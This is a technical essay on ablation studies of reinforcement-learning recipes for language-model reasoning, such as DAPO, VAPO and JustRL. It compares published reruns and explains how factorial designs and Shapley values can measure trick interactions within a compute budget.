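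The tricks in *DAPO* are the easiest to follow from paper to paper. *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for verl, the open-source training library the DAPO team built its code on, reports reruns of DAPO itself. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) added DAPO's overlong penalty to a much simpler recipe. Liu and colleagues tested several of the tricks on smaller models, as did Lian. In the table, an "aligned" model is one that had further training after pretraining.

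| Experiments | Starting model | Training questions | Length limit (tokens) | Code | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 17,000 mathematics problems | 20,480 | verl | One set of values, no search described |
| verl | Qwen2.5-32B, base | The same 17,000 | 20,480 | verl | DAPO's values |
| He and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The same 17,000 | About 15,000 | verl | Fixed values from common practice |
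| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B, base and aligned | Sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, from easy to hard | 8,000 in most runs | ROLL | One shared setup, with some sweeps of the clipping limit |
| Lian | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown number puzzles | 2,048 in tests | verl | One setting varied at a time |

### Dynamic sampling and the order of DAPO's steps

DAPO's main table adds five tricks in one of 120 possible orders. The reruns in verl's documentation cover the last three rows.

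| Recipe | AIME 2024 score in DAPO | Step | Score in verl's reruns | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | | | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 | | |
| + clip higher | 38 | 2 | | |
| + overlong penalty | 41 | 3 | 44 | |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 | 50 | 6 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 | 52 | 2 |

Dynamic sampling is the last technique added in DAPO's table and shows the largest gain, 8 of the 20 points. In a separate experiment, the DAPO team added it to what they call a baseline setting, where it reached the same accuracy as the run without it, but sooner. If that setting was close to plain GRPO, adding dynamic sampling first in the table would have shown a gain of about zero, and the other four techniques would have accounted for all 20 points instead of 12.

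Dynamic sampling could plausibly help more at the end because it replaces questions for which all of the model's sampled answers are correct. *DAPO* shows that the share of such questions keeps growing during training. A recipe whose other tricks keep improving the model has more of these questions to replace, so dynamic sampling would complement those tricks.

The reruns suggest a smaller effect. Removing dynamic sampling from the full recipe lowered the score from 52 to 50, with the same GPUs and software in both runs. Two members of the DAPO team did the reruns, so they knew the recipe well, but the check is not independent.

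The order of the tricks can't explain why one comparison gives 8 points and the other 2, because both compare the full recipe with the same recipe minus dynamic sampling. Chance might explain it. If each of the four scores has a training standard deviation of 1 point and a sampling error of 1.1 points, the 6-point disagreement is about two standard errors. The true error could be larger, since verl does not report how many answers per problem it averaged to get its scores.

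The gain from token-level loss, by contrast, rose from 1 point in DAPO's table to 6 in the reruns. That comparison is less controlled, because the run that scored 44 used different GPUs and an older software image. According to the documentation, one speed setting in the generation software might also lower a model's performance, for reasons the developers had not found. Some of the 6 points may therefore come from the computing setup. Together, token-level loss and dynamic sampling still add a similar amount in both cases, 9 points in DAPO's table and 8 in the reruns, though the split between them differs.

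Lian found no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling. With eight answers per question, accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. Dynamic sampling also made each step over 25 percent longer. The DAPO team had reported little change in total training time because their model needed fewer steps, but Lian saw no such reduction. Lian's model was about a twentieth the size of DAPO's and learned from arithmetic puzzles, so this result is weak evidence about the original recipe.

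Lian's explanation also doesn't fit dynamic sampling as DAPO defines it. In Lian's example, dynamic sampling removes the correct answers to a question and leaves only inferior ones to compare. DAPO removes a question with all its answers, and only when the answers are all right or all wrong. So either Lian's code worked like the example and tested a different method, or it followed DAPO and the result needs another explanation.

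Of these four comparisons, only DAPO's own table shows a large gain in final accuracy. Someone using DAPO's recipe on a similar model might reasonably expect dynamic sampling to speed up training, but should not count on an 8-point gain in accuracy.

### Answers that run too long

Overlong filtering has the second-largest step in DAPO's table, 6 points, but the finished recipe doesn't include it. According to verl, most of the paper's experiments, including the best run, left filtering out because it overlaps with the overlong penalty. The table doesn't show at which row the team turned it off. If they turned it off when they added the penalty, the penalty's 3 points measure the effect of replacing the filter with the penalty. If they turned it off in the last row, the 8 points for dynamic sampling include the effect of removing the filter, so that step is not a pure leave-one-out drop.

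The overlap is another reason credit depends on order. If the penalty had come first, it might have accounted for most of the 6 points and left little for filtering.

The value of filtering also depends on the length limit. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B models, filtering helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but most of the benefit disappeared at 20,000. They found that answers cut off at the short limit were more often reasonable attempts that had run out of room, while those cut off at the long limit were more often repetitive text that never ended. At the long limit, exempting cut-off answers from punishment therefore preserved little useful reasoning.

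By that account, filtering should have done little for DAPO, which had a limit of 20,480 tokens. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because DAPO's model was four times larger and its score came from only 30 problems. But they give little reason to expect filtering to add 6 points to a new recipe with a long limit.

The overlong penalty has the most striking reversal. He and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a fixed set of hyperparameters and clip higher. They used no dynamic sampling, length penalty or separate training stages. Their ablation added changes to this recipe:

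| Recipe | AIME 2024 score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clip higher | 55 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| + overlong penalty | 50 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| + overlong penalty and a more lenient verifier | 45 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. He and colleagues think the penalty pushed the model toward short answers before it had explored which approaches worked. The low entropy fits this account but doesn't prove it, because a model that settled on a narrow set of answers for another reason would also have low entropy. A more direct test would be to train with the penalty while keeping entropy high by another method.

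Without any penalty, the average answer shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 within the first 1,000 steps. The penalty applied only to the last 4,000 tokens before the limit, so it would have started at about 11,000 tokens. The scores separated only after about 2,000 steps, when a typical answer in the base recipe was far too short to be penalized, though answers to the hardest questions may still have been long enough. The share of answers that the penalty affected would show whether it could plausibly have had such a large effect.

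The more lenient verifier was meant to stop the training program from marking correct answers wrong. To explain why it hurt, He et al. suggest that the strict verifier may have given a more varied training signal, or that its exact formatting requirement may have encouraged more careful work. But they tested the lenient verifier only together with the penalty, so we can't tell whether it would have hurt the base recipe. If v is the missing score with the lenient verifier alone, the interaction is 45 − 50 − v + 55, or 50 − v.

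He and colleagues report no repeated runs. They applied the base recipe to a second starting model, but that doesn't measure variation between runs of the same recipe. The paper gives different AIME 2024 scores for the base recipe: 52.6 in the main results, 55 in the ablation and 58 on the training curve in the opening figure. The choice of checkpoint or test settings could explain this spread, which is as large as the penalty's apparent effect.

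The curves in the ablation presumably share one test setup, which makes that comparison fairer. Under the same noise assumptions as before, a 5-point gap between two runs is a little over two standard errors. The gap lasted for about 1,000 steps, so sampling error at one checkpoint is unlikely to explain it, though a lucky or unlucky run could.

He et al. note that they tested only two changes, on mathematics, with 1.5-billion-parameter models. They can't tell which part of their recipe makes it work, and they leave open whether other tricks would help or become necessary in longer training.

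The length penalty's 3-point gain in DAPO and 5-point loss in JustRL could both be correct. DAPO started from a base model that had to learn to write long answers, while JustRL started from a model whose answers were already long and gradually got shorter during training. DAPO may also have compared the penalty with filtering out cut-off answers, whereas the JustRL ablation compared it with marking them wrong.

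### Clip higher, token-level loss and normalization

The JustRL recipe may contain more of DAPO than its description suggests. He and colleagues used verl's default version of GRPO, and verl lists token-level loss as the default. If the version they used had the same default, their recipe includes two of DAPO's four changes, clip higher and token-level loss, and its results are not evidence that token-level loss is unnecessary.

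Similar details may explain why clip higher helped DAPO's base model but not the ones that Liu and colleagues tested. Clipping affected only about 0.3 percent of tokens in their base models, so raising the limit could not change much. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models, but the number of updates may matter too. DAPO makes 16 updates from each batch of answers, and each one moves the policy further from the version that generated them. Liu and colleagues seem to have made only one update per batch, since their global batch size of 1,024 included all the answers, and clipping has much less effect in that case. Recording the share of clipped tokens takes almost no effort and would help readers predict whether clip higher matters in their setup.

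The best upper clipping limit varied with model size. Among the aligned models, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving up to a limit of 0.32, the highest tested, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at DAPO's value of 0.28. An ablation that used 0.28 for both would have understated the benefit of clip higher on the smaller model.

These differences are probably small. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the aligned models by only about 2 percent in the baseline experiments, which leaves little room for one trick to beat another. The published configuration also lists a single seed, 42, and 500 training steps. The shaded bands on the curves show how much one run fluctuated over time, not how much a second run would differ.

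The effect of advantage normalization depends on how difficult the training questions are. Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation made training less stable on easy questions but made little difference on hard ones. If 99 percent of the answers in a batch are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is about 0.1. Dividing by it makes every advantage ten times larger, so a few wrong answers can dominate the update. If half the answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it only doubles the advantages. The ScaleRL experiments found little difference between normalization methods, but that could be true for the questions they used and still mislead someone training on easier ones.

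On the base models, the best method subtracted the average reward for each question's group of answers but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A group of eight answers with only one mistake has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it would inflate that group's advantages.

### Small bundles against large ones

Liu and colleagues combined this normalization with token-level loss in a method they called Lite PPO, which uses PPO's clipped loss without a value model. On the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models, Lite PPO outperformed both GRPO and the full DAPO bundle. On the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Tricks or Traps?*

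Liu and colleagues credit Lite PPO's advantage on the larger model partly to token-level loss, but DAPO uses token-level loss too, so that can't explain the advantage over DAPO. The two recipes differ in normalization, clip higher, the handling of long answers and dynamic sampling, any of which could be responsible. Running DAPO with only its normalization changed would be a good first test.

Lite PPO also had an advantage because Liu and colleagues chose its two tricks for doing well in isolated tests on the same models and benchmarks. DAPO's settings came from a model with 32 billion parameters and a much higher length limit, and Liu and colleagues describe no retuning for the smaller models. The result is good evidence that copying the whole DAPO bundle to a small base model can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that two tricks would have been enough for DAPO's original model.

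He and colleagues make a similar comparison with ProRL-V2, a recipe with nine training stages, scheduled length penalties and dynamic sampling. Starting from the same model, their simple recipe used about half the estimated compute and averaged 54.9 percent over nine benchmarks, against 53.1 for ProRL-V2. The estimate assumes that dynamic sampling discards half of what the model generates. Without that assumption, the two compute estimates would be about equal.

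The comparison shows that a model can reach this level without most of ProRL-V2's tricks. It is not an ablation of ProRL-V2, because the training data and many settings also differed. Removing any one of the tricks from ProRL-V2 might still cause a large drop in performance, if thousands of steps of uninterrupted training gave the simple recipe the same benefit as that trick.

An attempt to reproduce VAPO also ended with fewer components than the original recipe. Gong and colleagues needed a baseline for their new method of estimating advantages, but VAPO's code was not public, so they wrote their own version. It included the extra loss on correct answers and the length-adaptive λ, and they used it to train Qwen3-4B with VAPO's settings. The score rose quickly but leveled off after about 200 steps, while entropy fell fast. They then kept the adaptive λ, matched everything else to their own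 method, and got better results.

The extra loss, whose removal lowered VAPO's score by 6 points, is a plausible cause here because it makes the model more likely to repeat answers that already worked, which can reduce entropy. But Gong and colleagues didn't remove it separately. They changed the training configuration at the same time, and they don't list every VAPO trick in their version. The most important omission is whether it included clip higher, which is meant to keep entropy from collapsing.

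The simpler baseline also kept parts of VAPO other than the adaptive λ. Gong and colleagues used value pretraining, the trick whose removal lowered VAPO's score most, in all their PPO runs. They also sampled eight answers to each question, a form of VAPO's group sampling. Their formula for the adaptive λ differed from VAPO's too, giving 0.9875 instead of 0.95 for a 400-token answer. Their experience is a useful warning about copying VAPO to a small model from its description, but it can't show which of the seven tricks are necessary.

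### Building up from almost nothing

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, started with a minimal baseline and added to it. The baseline generates one answer to each of 32 questions per update and uses the reward itself, 0 or 1, in place of an advantage. They first added GRPO's advantage, then increased the number of answers per question from 1 to 64. They tested three small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

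| Model and dataset | Before training | Minimal baseline | + GRPO advantage | + 64 answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0 | 45 | 48 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 2 | 46 | 56 | 63 |
| OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 0 | 60 | 65 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 22 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 9 | 27 | 31 | 37 |
| OLMo-2-1B, MATH | 19 | 19 | 19 | 23 |

The test of GRPO's advantage is well designed because it separates the effect of using the group average from the effect of training on more answers. Xie and colleagues generated eight answers per question to calculate the advantage but updated the model on only one of them. The advantage added 0 to 10 points of accuracy, and 64 answers per question added another 4 to 17. Larger batches mattered less. With eight answers per question, going from 32 questions to 128 changed accuracy by −2 to +5 points. The paper gives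 this range as 0 to 5, which leaves out the 2-point loss for Llama on GSM8K.

On GSM8K, the minimal baseline seems to produce most of the improvement, but its gains are probably inflated. Before training, all three models scored 2 percent or less on GSM8K but between 9 and 22 percent on the harder MATH problems, most likely because the GSM8K grader required an answer format that the models had not yet learned. If so, much of the 44- to 60-point gain came from learning the format, which almost any working recipe would have achieved. The MATH results are a better guide to the relative value of the tricks. On MATH, the advantage and the extra answers together added 10 points each for Qwen and Llama, which was twice the baseline's gain for Qwen but only about half of it for Llama.

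One of these results supports an earlier ablation in VAPO. With 256 answers per update, sampling eight answers to each of 32 questions beat sampling one answer to each of 256 questions in all six cases, by 1 to 16 points. VAPO's score dropped by 5 points after a similar reduction in answers per question, although VAPO uses a value model and far larger batches. The benefit appeared in very different recipes, though its size varied widely.

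The test sets contain 1,319 and 5,000 problems, so test noise is smaller than on AIME. But Xie and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and differences of a point or two between these models could easily be due to chance.

### Wrong, or right only for one recipe

When a trick fails in a new recipe, the original ablation may have been wrong, or it may have been right only for its own recipe. Rerunning the original recipe can show which is true, but a failure on a much smaller model can't, because a correct ablation at 32 billion parameters is compatible with almost any result at 1.5 billion. Of the experiments in this section, only those in verl repeat an original recipe closely enough to tell.

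The rerun's results give some reason to think that DAPO's table was wrong about how much individual steps contribute. The gain from dynamic sampling was a quarter of the original in the rerun, and the table includes a filter that the best run did not use. *DAPO* mentions no repeated runs for its table, and warns that small changes in data or hyperparameters can grow into large differences during training. The recipe as a whole shows no sign of failing, since the rerun scored 52 against the original 50.

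For the other tricks, the evidence fits local validity better than noise. Filtering helped under a short length limit and mostly stopped helping under a long one. Dividing by the standard deviation caused trouble on easy questions, as a simple calculation predicts. If the original results had been pure noise, we would not expect later results to depend on conditions in this way. But the later results also come mostly from single runs, so some of the apparent patterns may be chance.

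*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, because its result reversed when the team changed another part of the reward. The team trained models to answer questions with a search engine, comparing a reward for exactly correct answers with one that gave partial credit for overlapping words. A 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly correct answers 39.1 percent of the time when trained with partial credit and 42.2 percent with the strict reward. Under partial credit, the model had learned to avoid answering, since giving no answer earned the same zero as a wrong one. After the team added small penalties for skipping a search or an answer, partial credit reached 42.9 percent. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal, with 28.8 percent for partial credit, 29.7 for the strict reward and 32.1 for partial credit with penalties.

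Anyone who had run only the first comparison would have rejected partial credit, and been right to for that recipe. But Xu and colleagues don't report a run that combines the strict reward with the penalties. The penalties might have helped the strict reward just as much, in which case partial credit would still be the worse choice.

Replications can also be wrong. A team that reimplements a rival's recipe as a baseline has less reason to tune it than its inventors did, and may miss a detail that the original paper left out. VAPO's table is especially hard to judge because there is no public code. The version that Gong and colleagues wrote could have failed because of the smaller model, a missing detail or a trick that never worked as well as the table suggests. The most direct test would be to rerun the full VAPO recipe on its original model, with and without the extra loss on correct answers.

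## Designs that measure interactions within a compute budget

Some questions about published recipes remain unanswered because one run is missing. The VAPO table has no run of plain PPO with value pretraining alone, and the ScaleRL ablation has no run that removes both CISPO and FP32 precision. Experimenters can avoid such gaps by choosing in advance which combinations of tricks to test, sometimes with no more runs than a leave-one-out ablation takes.

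Seven tricks, each on or off, can form 128 recipes. A full factorial design trains all of them. A fractional factorial trains a balanced subset, in which each trick is on in half the runs and any two tricks are on together in a quarter. A trick's average effect is the average score of the runs with it minus the average score of the runs without it. A leave-one-out drop is the trick's effect with every other trick on, so the two numbers can differ.

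### More precision from the same runs

In an eight-run factorial, four runs have a given trick on and four have it off. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of each four has variance s²/4, and the trick's average effect, which is the difference between the two averages, has variance s²/2. In an eight-run leave-one-out ablation, each effect is the difference between one run of the full recipe and one run without the trick, so its variance is 2s². The factorial's standard error is therefore half the ablation's. To match it, the ablation would need 27 runs, six of the full recipe and three of each of the seven removals.

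Clinical researchers use factorial designs for the same reason. Watkins and Newbold describe IMPROVE-2, a trial of seven components of a depression treatment. It needed 632 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect of any one component. Seven separate two-group trials would each need about that many, or more than 4,400 in total. The trial used a 10 percent false-positive rate, double the usual one, to lower the risk of discarding a component that works. Someone simplifying a training recipe could reasonably do the same.

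The comparison assumes that the average effect and the drop are about the same size. If tricks depend on each other, the drop is larger. When it is twice the average effect, the two eight-run designs detect the trick's effect equally well. When tricks overlap, the average effect is larger than the drop, and the factorial's advantage grows. In the hypothetical three-trick recipe that went from 30 to 50, trick A has a drop of 3 points but an average effect of 8. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) advises researchers to decide whether they want average effects or effects at one fixed setting before they choose a design.

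The table compares designs for seven tricks, with one run of each recipe. In its first two rows, a trick's effect means its drop.

| Design | Runs | Variance of a trick's effect | Pair interactions | What the design mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 2s² | None | A trick's own effect and all its interactions |
| Leave-one-out plus every pair removed | 29 | 2s² | All 21, variance 4s² | Pair interactions and larger ones |
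| Fractional factorial | 8 | s²/2 | None | Each average effect and three pair interactions |
| Fractional factorial | 16 | s²/4 | Seven sums of three, variance s² | Pair interactions with each other, average effects with three-way interactions |
| Fractional factorial | 64 | s²/16 | All 21, variance s²/4 | Pair interactions and five-way ones |
| Full factorial | 128 | s²/32 | All 21, variance s²/8 | Nothing |

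Statisticians call this mixing "confounding". *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives the example of a chemical process in which the temperature falls from 250 to 200 degrees whenever the catalyst rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. The data can't show which change affected the yield. Software packages grade designs by "resolution". At resolution III, average effects are mixed with pair interactions. At resolution IV, average effects are separate from pair interactions, but pair interactions are still mixed with each other. At resolution V, the pair interactions are separate too. For seven tricks, Minitab lists resolution III with 8 runs and resolution IV with 16 or 32. *Creating clear designs* gives 64 runs for resolution V.

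### Eight switch settings, worked through

Suppose a baseline scores 20. Trick A adds 4 points, B adds 2, C adds 6 and E adds 2, while D, F and G have no effect. When A and B are both on, they add another 8 points. For simplicity, the scores have no noise. The experimenter doesn't know any of this and trains the eight recipes on the left of this table. Each recipe on the right reverses every switch in its counterpart on the left.

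| Tricks on | Score | Tricks on in the mirror image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 42 | None | 20 |
| A, B, D | 34 | C, E, F, G | 28 |
| A, C, E | 32 | B, D, F, G | 22 |
| B, C, F | 28 | A, D, E, G | 26 |
| A, F, G | 24 | B, C, D, E | 30 |
| B, E, G | 24 | A, C, D, F | 30 |
| C, D, G | 26 | A, B, E, F | 36 |
| D, E, F | 22 | A, B, C, G | 40 |

On the left, the four recipes with C score 42, 32, 28 and 26, which average 32. The four without it average 26, so C's average effect is 6. The same calculation for the other tricks gives:

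| Trick | First 8 runs | Mirror 8 runs | All 16 runs | Drop from the full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first eight runs, D appears to add 4 points, although it does nothing. D is on in those runs exactly when A and B are both on or both off, so half of their 8-point interaction shows up as an effect of D. This happens because the design fits seven tricks into eight runs. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* explains that the design saves runs "at the expense of confounding main effects with any two-way interactions".

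In the mirror runs, D is on when exactly one of A and B is on, so the same interaction lowers D's estimated effect. Averaging the two estimates gives zero, which is D's true effect. This cancellation is why the 16-run design keeps average effects separate from pair interactions.

The two estimates for D differ by 8 points, which is the sum of three interactions: A with B, C with G, and E with F. The 16 runs can't separate these three. *Alternatives to resolution IV screening designs in 16 runs* (Jones and Montgomery, 2010) notes that experimenters frequently have to add runs to resolve this ambiguity, and offers 16-run designs for six, seven and eight factors that avoid complete confounding. In the example, the experimenter could test the most likely pair by removing A alone, B alone, and both together from the full recipe. Those runs would score 30, 32 and 28, against 42 for the full recipe.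 The interaction between A and B is then 42 − 30 − 32 + 28 = 8 points, which accounts for the whole difference.

### Averaging over every order

A trick's Shapley value is the average of the credit it would get from cumulative ablations in every possible order. Three tricks have six possible orders. In the recipe that went from 30 to 50, A gets 10 points in two orders, 3 points in three orders and 16 points in one order, so its Shapley value is 7.5. B's is 6.5 and C's is 6.

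With seven tricks, exact Shapley values generally require a full factorial, which covers all 5,040 orders in which the tricks can be added. Adding the tricks one at a time in a single order and then in its reverse, with a training run at each step, takes fewer runs. The two orders share the baseline and the full recipe, so they need 14 runs in total. If no interaction involves more than two tricks, averaging each trick's contribution over the two orders gives its exact Shapley value, because each pair's interaction is credited to one trick in the first order and to the other in the reverse.

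Under that same assumption, a trick's average effect in a factorial also equals its Shapley value. The 16-run factorial estimates it with variance s²/4, a quarter of the s² from averaging an order and its reverse, and takes only two more runs. *FACTORS* (Kim, Jeong and Oh, 2025) estimates Shapley values from incomplete factorial data, assuming that average effects and pair interactions are enough. When that assumption fails, these shortcuts give wrong values. The three-trick recipe has a three-way interaction of −6, and averaging the order A, B, C with its reverse gives 6.5, 8.5 and 5 instead of the Shapley values 7.5, 6.5 and 6.

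Exact Shapley values take much less compute to calculate when components can be switched on or off without training. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language-model agents through prompts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering 100 questions, scored from 0 to 1, the Shapley value was 0.177 for tool use and −0.029 for planning.

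A component with a Shapley value near zero can hurt one recipe and be harmless in another. Reflection's Shapley value was 0.004, but in ten repeats, adding reflection to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193, while adding it to tool use with structured reasoning changed the score from 0.215 to 0.220.

Liu also found that a model with no interactions explained 91.6 percent of the variation between the 32 combinations, and concluded that developers can assess components independently. That conclusion is too strong, because tool use alone accounts for most of the variation. Combinations with tool use averaged 0.204, and those without it averaged 0.043. The good overall fit is therefore weak evidence of how the other four components combine, and those are the ones a developer would be unsure about.

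An estimate that takes more compute may also rank components the same way leave-one-out does. *Agent That Matters* found that leave-one-out was a reliable proxy for more complex estimates in hierarchical teams of language-model agents. However, one role in those teams, the product manager, was close to indispensable, and either method would detect that. Two redundant tricks would be a harder test, because removing only one of them may have little effect.

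### Removing suspected groups

Removing several tricks at once extends a leave-one-out table with the least extra compute. For two tricks, this takes one extra run. Their interaction, with all the other tricks on, is the sum of their separate drops minus their joint drop. For A and B in the three-trick recipe, it is 3 + 2 − 18 = −13.

The experimenter has to guess which tricks overlap, but can usually find candidate pairs by considering how the tricks work. CISPO and FP32 precision are one such pair, and overlong filtering and the overlong penalty are another.

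Another useful group consists of every trick that caused only a small drop in score when removed alone. Removing them all produces the simpler recipe someone might want to use. If the score falls only slightly, the experimenter can stop there. If it falls a lot, removing half the group at a time narrows down the cause. With four tricks in the group, this starts with two more runs, each removing two tricks.

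Joint removal can miss interactions that cancel each other out within the group, and it doesn't test pairs that nobody suspected of interacting. Finding these interactions requires either removing every pair in turn, which brings the total to 29 runs, or using a factorial design.

### Three large studies

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare over 50 implementation choices. They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture, putting together those they expected to interact. In each experiment, they picked the settings in one group at random and held all other settings fixed at a configuration close to standard PPO. They included the learning rate in every group because they suspected that it interacts with many other choices.

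For each value of a choice, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations with that value, rather than the average. This is roughly the score to expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group and keeping the best. It is therefore closer to a retuned drop than to an average effect, and a few disastrous combinations barely affect it.

The study found large effects from choices that papers rarely mention. Starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66 percent. Clipping the value loss, a step in the original PPO code that the PPO paper didn't mention, hurt performance at every threshold. Normalizing the value function was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Because each experiment varied only one group of choices, the study could not detect interactions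 between groups, except those with the learning rate.

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, looked for interactions between methods from different groups. They started from Soft Actor-Critic, a continuous-control agent whose critic network estimates the value of actions. They chose three methods that keep the critic from overestimating, three general ways of regularizing neural networks, and three methods that preserve the agent's ability to keep learning. Taking at most one method from each group gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 agents. They ran each agent on 14 tasks at two update rates, with ten seeds per combination, for about 17,900 runs in total.

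Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights, did poorly when added alone, so an add-one test would have rejected it. But weight decay combined with periodic resets of the whole network did better than either method by itself.

Methods against overestimation showed the opposite pattern, often lowering an agent's score when added to network regularization or resets. Layer normalization, a general technique for stabilizing networks, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. Something similar may have happened to double Q-learning in Rainbow. Nauman and colleagues never combined two methods from the same group, so they could not test, for example, whether layer normalization and weight decay overlap.

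*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, an ICML 2026 paper, studied agents that enter machine-learning competitions. It tested 16 configurations of five components on 100 competitions with three seeds, and 4,016 of about 4,800 runs succeeded. Eight of the configurations form a full factorial of three components (splitting the work among several agents, keeping a structured memory, and planning before writing code), but the 16 together are not a standard fractional factorial. The scores are the percentage of past competitions in which the agent earned a medal.

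| Components added to the baseline | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4 |
| Several agents | 44.1 |
| Memory | 53.8 |
| Planning | 53.1 |
| Several agents and memory | 45.2 |
| Several agents and planning | 44.8 |
| Memory and planning | 53.2 |
| All three | 43.1 |

The average effects are −8.8 points for using several agents, +0.2 for memory and −0.3 for planning. The paper reports that all three components together did worse than their separate effects predict, and calls this negative synergy. It reports the shortfall as 3.4 points, but the table gives 3.1.

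Even that is doubtful, because the study includes another configuration with the same five settings, and it scored 38.7. The 4.4-point gap between these supposedly identical configurations is larger than the interaction. Either the second configuration differed in an undocumented way, or the noise is large enough to produce the claimed synergy by itself. The evidence that using several agents does harm is more convincing, because the harm was between 8 and 10 points with three, five or ten rounds of revision.

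Excluding failed runs can also change the measured gap between configurations. Scores on the study's second benchmark, which ranks agents against people in current competitions, exclude them. The baseline reached the 81st percentile and the most complex configuration the 67th. But 10 percent of the baseline's runs failed, compared with 21 percent for the complex configuration. If those rates also held on this benchmark and a failure counted as zero, the gap would grow from about 14 points to 20.

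### Recipes that nobody would use

The usual objection to factorials is that most of their runs test recipes of no practical interest. In the eight-run design above, only one run uses the full recipe, and the other seven each switch off four tricks. Someone who plans to use six or seven tricks may not care how C performs when combined with only D and G.

Many of these recipes may also fail to train. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that when they set all their choices at random, agents made little or no progress. In a factorial over VAPO's seven tricks, half the runs would lack value pretraining and would probably collapse. If length-adaptive λ were worth 10 points in healthy runs and nothing in collapsed ones, its average effect would be 5 points, which describes neither case. If three of the seven tricks were indispensable, only one recipe in eight would work.

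A chance collapse does more damage in a factorial than in a leave-one-out table. If a removal run in a leave-one-out table scores 40 points too low, it distorts only the measured drop for that component. In an eight-run factorial, the same error shifts all seven average effects by 10 points, some up and some down, because every run enters every comparison.

The best approach is to leave the indispensable tricks on and vary the others. Andrychowicz and colleagues did something similar by varying one group at a time around a good configuration. In VAPO, an experimenter could keep value pretraining and separate λ values, whose removal lowers the score most. The other five tricks fit into a 16-run design of resolution V, which measures all five average effects and all ten pair interactions. Most of these runs should train properly, though some of the five tricks may also protect against collapse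 when others are off.

The objection about unrealistic recipes is harder to dismiss, because it depends on the question. If the full recipe is fixed and the experimenter only wants to know what each removal would cost, leave-one-out is the better design. A factorial can predict a drop, provided that interactions among three or more tricks are negligible:

drop = average effect + half the sum of the trick's pair interactions.

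In the worked example, A's average effect is 8 and its only interaction is 8, which gives the correct drop of 12. But each estimated interaction adds noise to the predicted drop. With five tricks and 16 runs, that prediction has variance 1.25s². A leave-one-out ablation that splits 16 runs into six of the full recipe and two with each trick removed estimates each drop with variance 0.67s².

Factorial designs are better when the experimenter expects to remove several tricks, or when other teams will copy only some of them. Many teams copy selectively, as JustRL and Lite PPO did with DAPO's tricks. Those teams need to know how the recipe performs with several tricks off.

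### What to do with 10, 30 or 100 runs

With about 10 runs and seven tricks, leave-one-out is usually the best choice. Three runs go to the full recipe and one to each removal. An eleventh run can test the simplified recipe directly by removing every trick whose individual removal seemed to cause only a small drop. An eight-run factorial makes more sense for screening seven new tricks when none seems indispensable and only one or two are likely to matter. If the list can be narrowed to four tricks, an eight-run design can separate average effects from pair interactions.

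A budget of about 30 runs can start with the same ten, which show which tricks are indispensable. If there are two, the experimenter leaves them on and uses the 16-run design for the other five. The version of that design that includes the full recipe has a simple structure:

- the full recipe
- the ten recipes with two of the five tricks removed
- the five recipes with only one of the five left on

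The experimenter has already run the full recipe three times, so this adds 15 runs. The five single removals from the first stage belong to the other half of the full factorial, and the experimenter can include them when estimating the effects. That leaves five runs to repeat the most promising simplified recipe.

If six tricks remain, 16 runs give clear average effects but mix the pair interactions with one another, so the last few runs should test the pairs most likely to interact. If the experimenter already knows that no trick is indispensable, they can skip the first stage and run a 32-run factorial design on all seven. A well-chosen design of this size separates 15 of the 21 pair interactions from all the others.

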